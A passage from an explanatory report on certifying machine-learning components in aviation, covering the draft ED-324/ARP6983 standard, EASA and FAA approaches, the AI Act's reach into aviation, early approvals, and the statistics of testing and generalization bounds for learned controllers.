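| bfloat16 (32-bit cut to 16 bits) | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

The tolerance of 0.008 appears too large. The formula for R² uses the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A conversion could worsen both by raising outputs that were too high and lowering those that were too low. Using the average absolute error accounts for this and reduces the tolerance to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point is right at the limit. The comparison also covers only the sampled inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

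Bezzecchi and colleagues note that when a constituent consists of several items, developers can confirm that the copy is faithful only after integrating them.

### An accelerator and its compiler

Large networks often need a dedicated chip, and then the evidence has to cover the chip and its compiler too. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in an image-recognition network. The open-source design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Daedalean, EASA's partner on the landing system, has used a similar accelerator.

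The accelerator depended on a compiler called TVM, which transforms a network in so many ways that the result is hard to trace back to the original. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a replacement that works in separate steps. It turns a layer of the network into a matrix multiplication, pads the matrices with zeros, cuts them into blocks that fit the hardware and encodes the blocks as binary files. In the first layer of their test network, a 32-by-32-pixel image becomes a matrix with 784 rows and 25 columns. The new compiler pads this matrix to 32 columns and cuts it into 98 blocks of 16 by 16. A reviewer can inspect the output of every step, which provides the sort of traceability that DO-178C and DO-254 call for.

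The test network was LeNet-5, which has five layers and recognizes handwritten digits. The team ran it on two simulators, one of which simulates the hardware one clock cycle at a time, and both gave bit-accurate results. The calculation took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz, not counting the time to load and store data.

The matching results are good evidence that the compilation is correct for LeNet-5, though the paper treats them as proof. They provide little evidence that the compiler would handle another network correctly. The engineers also had to connect the layers by hand, and the cycle-by-cycle simulation covered only the part of the accelerator that does the arithmetic. Formal verification of the chip's design is still to come. An applicant would need much more than this to certify a product, although existing standards already describe most of what is missing.

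### Limits of the first issue

The first issue will apply to aircraft, with or without a crew, and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covers only models that developers train offline on labeled examples and freeze before use. As in EASA's guidance, the highest level it allows is Level C, so an applicant whose safety analysis requires Level A or B cannot use the standard. The committee has also left out information security and human factors. EASA has objectives for both, so a European applicant would have to meet those separately.

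In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." The FAA has a different worry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA expects requirements and evidence on six characteristics of each system:

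- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in the data
- its behavior inside and outside the ODD
- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The draft includes tests of the trained model, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. But the FAA's position has some merit, because learning assurance does not yet have a safety record like DO-178C's.

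### NASA's list of evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) is a NASA memorandum written to inform the FAA and the standards committees. It starts from the evidence an assessor would need, under six headings: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Like the draft, it concentrates on frozen networks trained offline on labeled examples. It cites the draft as a source, so the agreement between the two documents on many points is not independent confirmation.

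The two teams differ more on whether to repeat tests after conversion. Valot and colleagues read the draft as saying that developers need not repeat the earlier tests if the converted model stays close enough to the trained one. NASA's team wants performance measured on test data during development, on the final trained model and on the version that runs on the aircraft. For the aircraft version, they recommend including as much real-world data as possible, because a model can learn to exploit errors in a simulator and then do worse in flight. Repeating the tests costs more, but it can also reveal problems already present in the trained model.

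The NASA memorandum also suggests a replacement for code coverage. Engineers write a requirement in formal logic, use a tool to list the cases needed to show that each condition in the requirement matters, and then check that the dataset contains an example of each case. This resembles MC/DC, but applies to the requirement instead of the code. It works only for requirements that engineers can express in terms of the available data. The memorandum acknowledges that they cannot readily trace a perception requirement such as "detect the runway" down to pixels.

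The vocabulary is also unsettled. The draft, like EASA, treats stability and robustness as separate properties, while the memorandum uses "robustness" to mean that an intended behavior persists under limited changes to the input. An applicant who reports that a network is robust would have to specify which meaning they are using.

The memorandum does not settle how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. The draft goes further by basing its objectives on how severe a failure would be. But NASA's team points out that measures of model performance do not readily relate to safety objectives, which is a problem for a standard that equates the two. For example, we cannot tell from an average error of 0.053 in a weight estimate how often the estimate will be dangerously wrong.

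### A standard still in draft

The committee formed in 2019 and has repeatedly missed its target dates. In 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* projected a first public version of the standard for the second quarter of 2025. A taxonomy came out first, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which EUROCAE numbers ER-027. The 25-page document, issued on December 12, 2024, classifies AI techniques and contains no objectives or guidance.

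SAE International's first ballot on the draft standard ended on April 7, 2025, and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside reviewers to comment from August 1 until mid-September. At that point the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

That date has passed too. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026, and the next meeting on December 7. Reports on human factors and information security have the same year-end target. A collection of worked examples, once due in the second quarter of 2026, has moved to June 2027, along with supporting information and a study of what reinforcement learning would require. Even if the standard appears on time, its first users may have to work without those examples for about six months.

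## Which of these texts are binding, and what has been approved so far?

Neither EASA's Concept Paper nor the draft ED-324/ARP6983 is law. Following them does not guarantee approval, and an applicant may propose another approach. The weight such a text carries depends on its type, and Europe and the United States use much the same types.

The binding texts in Europe are Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law on civil aviation, and the more detailed acts that the European Commission adopts under it. In the United States, the binding text is Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which includes Section 25.1309. Acceptable means of compliance, which the FAA usually publishes as advisory circulars, are optional. Guidance explains what the regulator expects, and a roadmap sets out what it plans to do. An industry standard has no legal force until a regulator recognizes it, as the FAA and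 EASA did with DO-178C.

If a product has a novel feature that the rules don't address, the regulator can write a special condition, which is a binding requirement for that project alone.

| Text | Kind | Must an applicant follow it? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1139; US Title 14 | law | yes | in force |
| AI Act, Article 108 | law | no, it binds the European Commission | extended in July 2026 |
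| Special condition | rule for one project | yes, on that project | case by case |
| DO-178C | recognized industry standard | no, but an alternative needs justification | in use |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications | no | under review after consultation |
| EASA Concept Paper | guidance | no | Issue 2 final, Issue 3 in draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | industry standard | no | draft |
| FAA roadmap | plan | no | first version, July 2024 |

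### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In many sectors, manufacturers must meet these requirements directly. In civil aviation, Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that serve as safety components.

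A company developing a landing aid therefore deals with EASA under aviation law, not with a separate AI authority. The wording also gives the Commission some freedom to adapt the requirements to aviation.

The EU extended this duty in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives July 24 as the publication date and July 27 as the date of entry into force. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide that reproduces the text, the duty now covers seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which deal with aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The guide calls the change a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and procedures in place.

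The same regulation postpones parts of the AI Act. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the start date for high-risk uses the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring, moves from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028. The delay probably affects aviation only indirectly. The new aviation paragraphs contain no deadline, whereas the regulation requires the Commission's corresponding rules for machinery to apply by August 2, 2028. No fixed date for EASA's rules has moved, though the agency may now feel less pressure to finish them.

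### EASA's first proposal

EASA is preparing the aviation rules under project RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework, its means of compliance and guidance, changes to the rules for the areas in Article 108, and changes for other areas such as aerodromes. EASA expects to amend 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks, including those on aircraft design, maintenance, drones and pilot licensing.

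The first notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, came out on November 10, 2025. It contains proposed means of compliance and detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are technical standards that EASA issues itself. A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the existing regulations. Until that connection is made, the specifications would have little binding effect on someone applying to certify an aircraft, even if EASA adopted them unchanged.

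The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The 120mAGL Editorial Team, which writes about drone regulation, lists the main exclusions in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in service
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

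Hybrid AI combines machine learning with methods based on logic or stored knowledge. Waller, an EASA representative, gives large language models as an example of hybrid AI in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The third exclusion would therefore seem to rule them out for uses with a high safety impact.

Under EASA's proposal, organizations would have to assess risks, design the system around its human users and document how they comply. The risk assessment sorts hazards into five classes and assigns an assurance level, which the 120mAGL team says runs from AL2 to AL6. Air traffic software already has a scale with these names, on which AL2 roughly corresponds to Level B in aircraft software and AL3 to Level C. EASA may be using the same scale. If so, the proposal goes one grade higher than the Concept Paper, which stops at Level C. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*,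 EASA says only that it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. That position conflicts with Level 2B, where the human has only partial authority. EASA's answer is to require stronger safeguards as a system's authority increases. The disagreement may have little practical effect for some years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

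### What followed the consultation

EASA first asked for comments by February 10, 2026, and the consultation closed in March. On September 10, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared by then. EASA must consult on it and revise it before the Commission can amend the regulations, so binding European rules for learned components are probably more than a year away.

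EASA has moved faster with its guidance. The draft third issue of its Concept Paper is dated June 3, 2026, according to a paper it wrote for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 automation. EASA opened it to comments for ten weeks and describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap. Developers of reinforcement-learning controllers can now see what EASA may require, but NPA 2025-07 does not yet provide a route to approval.

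### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes no new regulations for learned components. Existing US rules require a system to perform its intended function (the stated job against which the FAA approves it) and to keep the effects of failures acceptable, whatever technology it uses. The agency expects these rules to be adequate, but it lacks an accepted method for showing that a learned component meets them.

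The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. A company may collect flight data and retrain a learned component, but each new version must go through safety assurance before release, which limits how often the company can update it. Learning AI has no single version to approve, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA thinks this might require constant monitoring or repeated certification, perhaps under new regulations. It treats the problem as a research topic and gives it a lower priority.

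The FAA also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, mainly because this can obscure who is responsible for safety. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for performing it safely shifts to the designer. Pilots might also expect the system to fail the way a person would. The FAA therefore says that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot." EASA's Concept Paper, by contrast, uses a virtual co-pilot as an example and uses the term human-AI teaming for Level 2.

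EASA has separate human-factors objectives for AI, while the FAA wants designers to use existing human-factors rules unless AI creates a risk that other automation does not. The FAA's approach avoids duplicating rules that already work, but a system that can redistribute tasks during a flight may well create an AI-specific risk.

The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually. It suggests beginning with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and using experimental aircraft and small drones to gain experience. On a small drone, Level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control. In 2024 the agency thought it might be possible to agree with other regulators on methods for highly critical learned components in three to five years.

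### What has followed the roadmap

The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024. In one, it would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and in the other, it would list points for them to discuss with the agency. Position papers based on several completed projects were to follow in early 2026. The roadmap gave no date for an advisory circular, which would offer all applicants a recognized method. It is unclear how many of these papers the FAA has issued. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that the agency still had no detailed certification rules for AI and was settling questions project by project.

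Research has continued in the meantime. The roadmap proposed a framework called Overarching Properties, which replaces a long list of objectives with an argument for three claims:

1. **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is right.
2. **Correctness:** the system does what the description says.
3. **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is acceptably safe.

The FAA considers innocuity, which concerns unintended behavior, the hardest property to show for AI. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied the framework to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. They used structured arguments and safety assessments at several levels to look for failures particular to machine learning. Such a study can show how an applicant might organize the evidence, but it is not an approval.

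*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, reviews methods for checking AI in uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, but the research behind it ended in September 2024.

### How the two regulators compare

| Point | EASA | FAA |
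|---|---|---|
| Order of work | general framework first, then particular uses | particular projects first, then general policy |
| Legislation | plans to amend existing aviation regulations | expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI |
| Route for applicants now | special conditions and certification review items | issue papers and, where necessary, special conditions |
| Main emphasis | assurance of the data, training and model | measured properties of the finished model |
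| Learning in service | not allowed | a research topic |
| Starting point for criticality | Level C or below in the Concept Paper | minor failure conditions, usually Level D |
| Human factors | extra objectives for AI | existing rules unless AI adds new risks |
| Ethics | part of the assessment | outside the roadmap, except where it affects safety |

The two agencies differ less in practice than their documents suggest. An FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item both record a novel question on a project and how the regulator and the applicant agree to settle it. EASA bases its project requirements on the Concept Paper, so its applicants have a better idea of what to expect. The FAA can fit the evidence to a real product without first writing rules for every technique. However, issue papers are not normally public, so later applicants may not learn much from earlier projects.

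An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* supports the FAA's approach, arguing that engineers should verify a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, not by whether it contains a neural network. This makes sense if testers can cover the behavior thoroughly, but otherwise how engineers built the feature matters, because it determines what other evidence is available.

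Differences between the FAA and EASA could be expensive for manufacturers that sell in both markets. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may have to certify the same component twice, and recommend that the agencies use the existing US-EU safety agreement to recognize each other's findings. In June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review work on certification routes and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

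### Approvals and applications so far

As of December 5, 2026, neither agency is known to have certified a learned controller for a safety-critical airborne role.

The best-documented project is a small one by Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier. Collins developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that takes much more computation. The network is a learned controller because it directly advises the pilot, but it is at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The issue paper covers several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

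This agreement settles what evidence Collins needs but does not certify a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the project shows novel machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. That conclusion is too broad because the project's network stands in for a known algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and check the network's output against it. They can't do this for a camera image, so the project shows little about how to certify a system that has to recognize what is in one.

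PilotEye, a more demanding case, is a system from Daedalean and the US avionics maker Avidyne that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images and alert the pilot. According to Daedalean's timeline, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item in April 2022. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. The timeline still shows certification as a future step, and neither regulator is known to have granted it since.

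In Europe, several aircraft and equipment makers have applied to EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that runway-overrun warning systems were likely to come first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 mentions no approvals and says developers are exploring AI assistance for aircrew. This is only weak evidence that EASA has granted none, because the paper lists documents and research, not products.

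Engineers computed the core decision tables of ACAS X, a safety-critical airborne collision-avoidance system, from an explicit model of how aircraft move and how bad different outcomes are. They did not train a neural network on examples of correct behavior, although the FAA's roadmap says that the system's standards use risk models "developed through machine learning." Researchers later trained the ACAS Xu neural networks to imitate such tables in less memory, but those networks are test cases for verification methods, not certified equipment.

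## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

Developers can test a learned component by running it for a long time and counting its failures. This can work if a failure would be minor, but it would take hundreds of thousands of years if a failure would be catastrophic. Counting a network's errors on a large set of labeled images is much faster, but developers then have to work out what an error rate per image means for a flight.

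### Failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If T is long enough to make this probability very small, a failure-free run is good evidence that the true rate is below λ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence sets the probability, α, to 0.05 and solves for T:

e^(−λT) = α, which gives T = ln(1/α) / λ

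Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the test has to last about 3/λ hours. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10 years |
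| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/λ hours instead of 3/λ. If the developers then correct the fault, they have a new version, and strictly the count of test hours restarts from zero.

These numbers support the regulators' decision to begin with less severe failures, because a company can run 3,000 hours of testing and perhaps 300,000. However, a network that shares its function's failure-rate limit with a camera, a computer and a display has to meet a lower limit. If the network is allotted a tenth of the function's limit, the test takes ten times as long.

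### Two arguments from 1993

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this case for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

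Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts, one of which is to use reliability growth models. These models extrapolate from the debugging record, since failures become rarer as programmers remove faults. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these data and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Even if the curve held that far, finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

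Redundancy works well for hardware, so engineers have tried it for software. Suppose three teams write the same program, a voter takes the majority answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testers can't confirm independence at very low failure rates either, because checking whether failures coincide would take as long as measuring the joint failure rate directly. The same objection applies to a group of neural networks, which probably share some weaknesses if they learned from the same images.

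Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a failure-free test. For someone with no earlier opinion, the probability that a system which has run for t hours without failure will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about one in a thousand.

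A more confident conclusion requires a strong belief before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini looked for ways to justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, the same kind of reasoning puts the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes the probability is 11/12, so the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. For learned controllers in safety-critical airborne roles, n is zero as far as anyone knows, and the formula gives one half.

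In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers cite these arguments to defend DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. These engineers reason that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, certification must rest on something else. Littlewood and Strigini disagree and want regulators to state how confident they are in a system before it enters service, even if that confidence is low. This objection is stronger for learned components, which lack the safety record of ordinary flight software.

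### What a generalization bound guarantees

EASA asks for generalization bounds with two parameters: ε, the largest acceptable gap between the error rates in development and in service, and δ, the probability that the gap exceeds ε.

EASA describes two ways to get such a bound. One uses the training data and a measure of the model's complexity called the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples for which some model of the given type could reproduce every possible set of labels. With n training examples and a VC dimension of d, the bound is:

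gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For neural networks, d generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. If d and n are both one million, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.83. A network that made no errors in training could then be wrong 83 percent of the time in service. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples.

The bound is so loose because it has to cover every network of that type, including any that memorized the training data. A network with enough weights can fit even random labels, so a perfect training score alone doesn't show that the network will work on new data. Training usually finds networks that do much better than the worst case, but the formula doesn't account for this. EASA suggests that compressing a network can lead to tighter bounds.

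The other way is to use a held-out test set, which played no part in training. The frozen network then has some fixed but unknown error rate, like a coin with an unknown bias, and its size no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound for n independent samples:

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). To know the error rate to within 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, a developer needs ln(40) / 0.000002, or about 1.8 million samples. A tolerance ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples. The developer also has to choose the network before seeing the test results. Using the same test set to choose the best of 100 networks would raise the number of samples to about 4.1 million.

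Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any error rate. If the network makes no mistakes on about 3,000 samples, that is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.001. But networks that interpret camera images do make mistakes, and safety engineers need to know how many they can tolerate.

### From a system limit to an image-level target

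*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works backward from the system's safety limit to the amount of testing needed. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward an area marked with a "no entry" sign. A camera sends images to a neural network, which looks for the sign, and conventional software decides whether to raise the alarm.

The pilots are also watching for signs, so a failure to warn them counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis limited the sign detector to 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. An airplane meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

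The system has time to examine 12 images as it approaches a sign. The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so the warning fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

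This equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1. At that rate, the formula gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the system still has some margin when the network misses the sign in one image out of ten.

To calculate how many test images are needed, Pai sets a tolerance of 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and allows a probability of 0.001 that the estimate is off by more. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent samples. That number is realistic for a development project, but the calculation leaves out false alarms.

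The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Successive video images look nearly alike, so a network that misses a sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Suppose that glare or faded paint makes one sign in a thousand invisible to the network in all 12 images. This adds only 0.001 to the average miss rate, which can easily stay under 0.1, but the warning fails for at least one sign in a thousand, which is five times the limit. In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, and the failure rate is 500 times the limit.

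Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. Meeting the requirement on individual images is therefore not enough. Pai also lists a requirement for whole taxi operations, which developers would have to test directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that they meet it, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed warnings. This is a lot of taxiing for a minor failure condition, though a fleet that records video could collect the data.

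### Certifying against a stated failure probability

Levy and Perl propose a procedure for regulating AI in general, modeled on aviation. First, a public authority decides what failure probability is acceptable and what input variations the system must handle. The developer then uses statistical tools to show that the system stays within the limit. These tools need only the network's outputs, not its weights.

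The tool RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a transformation, RoMA estimates from the curve how often the score would be high enough to cause an error. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the estimated error rates, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the total is below the authority's limit.

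Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake. They adopt a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. They report no measurements and do not work out the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples at 99 percent confidence, even if the margin of error were as large as the whole limit. A computer that tested a million images per second would need more than 70,000 years to get through them. The limit is per hour, while the tools estimate errors per input. If the camera took ten images per second and any error counted as a failure, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

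RoMA's bell curve can produce very small probabilities from far fewer samples, but only by extrapolating beyond the data. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks in which its estimates were within 1 percent of exact results. For a language model, the estimates were off by up to 0.17 percentage points. That is very accurate for an error rate of several percent, but the discrepancy is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The procedure also starts from images that the network already gets right, so it measures how easily small disturbances change correct answers and leaves out pedestrians the network never recognized.

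The proposal's first stage is more useful than its second, because requiring an authority to publish a limit before testing begins would prevent developers from choosing one that their product happens to meet. The second stage could also be practical for a limit of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

### Independent samples from real conditions

All these calculations assume that test samples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs the component receives in service. EASA includes this assumption in its definition of representative data.

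Samples are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose the 1.8 million images in the Hoeffding example come from 1,800 landings, with 1,000 images each. If all the images from one landing tend to succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has about 1,800 independent samples, and the tolerance grows from 0.001 to 0.03. The landings may also share a few runways, a camera and a season, which reduces that number further. A developer should therefore count landings, runways and days of weather as well as images.

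A test can also misstate the error rate if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in service. Imagine a network that errs in 20 percent of hazy images and 0.1 percent of clear ones. If hazy images make up 0.1 percent of the test set, the measured error rate is 0.12 percent. If they make up 2 percent of the images in service, the real rate is 0.5 percent, about four times higher. Adding more test images in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

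Developers can check the mix for conditions they have thought to measure. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day and image brightness, but warns that these tests may be too shallow for images. The checks also require knowing how often each condition occurs in service, which is often possible for a narrow system. A landing aid, for example, serves a known list of runways by day and in good visibility, and flight records show how pilots approach them. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience in which predictions from realistic tests proved accurate in later use. They also stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that they know of no way to convert it for a different environment.

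Representative sampling is harder for a learned controller that steers, because its actions affect what it encounters next. A small steering error can lead to a view of the runway that doesn't appear in any human pilot's recordings. Developers therefore have to test whole flights with the controller steering, in the air or in simulation.

### Ways to reduce the testing

Simulation is the obvious way to get more test hours. Butler and Finelli doubted that it would help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second, partly because testers also need time to check each answer. Computers are now much cheaper, and 10,000 of them, each running a simulation 34 times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in a year. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but said that it shifts the doubt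 to the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is right.

Doubt about the simulator's accuracy can outweigh the test results. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits some condition that would cause failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That possibility adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the catastrophic limit, and more simulated hours will not reduce it. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) calls expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents "so often wrong." EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added for cases such as the edge of the flight envelope. For networks that imitate an existing calculation, however, it allows an accurate model to supply all the test data.

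In importance sampling, testers choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then weight the results to correct for this. If a low-sun approach happens once in 10,000 flights and the network fails in one out of 100 of them, ordinary testing reveals one such failure per million flights. Testing only low-sun approaches reveals one failure per 100 tests, and multiplying that rate by 1/10,000 gives the true rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight. Levy and Perl's weights for glare and scratches rely on similar arithmetic. The method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for known hazards. It does not help with hazards that nobody has thought of, and any error in a hazard's estimated frequency carries through to the result.

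Airplanes in service log many hours in real conditions. The fleet of 1,000 airplanes would need only five weeks to log the hours for a major failure condition, but ten years for a hazardous one. A company could begin before approval by running the network on ordinary flights without showing its output to the pilots. A regulator could also approve the network for a minor role first and extend its use as the record grows. Building this record would require a reliable way to notice errors, since the network could miss another aircraft and the error would go unrecorded if the two never came close. Retraining is also a problem because the existing record comes from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so it is unclear how much credit the new version should get for that record.

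Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to get more from a limited test by adding an assessor's belief about whether the software has any faults. The assessor states only that belief, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program will never fail, and it then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then at least 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone with no earlier opinion. The chance never falls below 90 percent, however long the future period is.

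The result depends heavily on the original 90 percent confidence that the program has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how reliable such judgments are. An assessor might be able to defend the number for a short, simple program with a complete specification. A neural network that processes camera images and has a measured miss rate of 10 percent clearly has faults, so the method cannot be applied to it. Freedom from faults is more plausible for a small network with a few numerical inputs, if engineers can prove that its output is correct for every possible input.

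## What can mathematical proof establish about a neural network?

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including ones no tester would think to try, whereas a test shows what a network does on one input. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs in service. Researchers have developed and compared proof methods largely on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system.

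### Forty-five networks in place of a table

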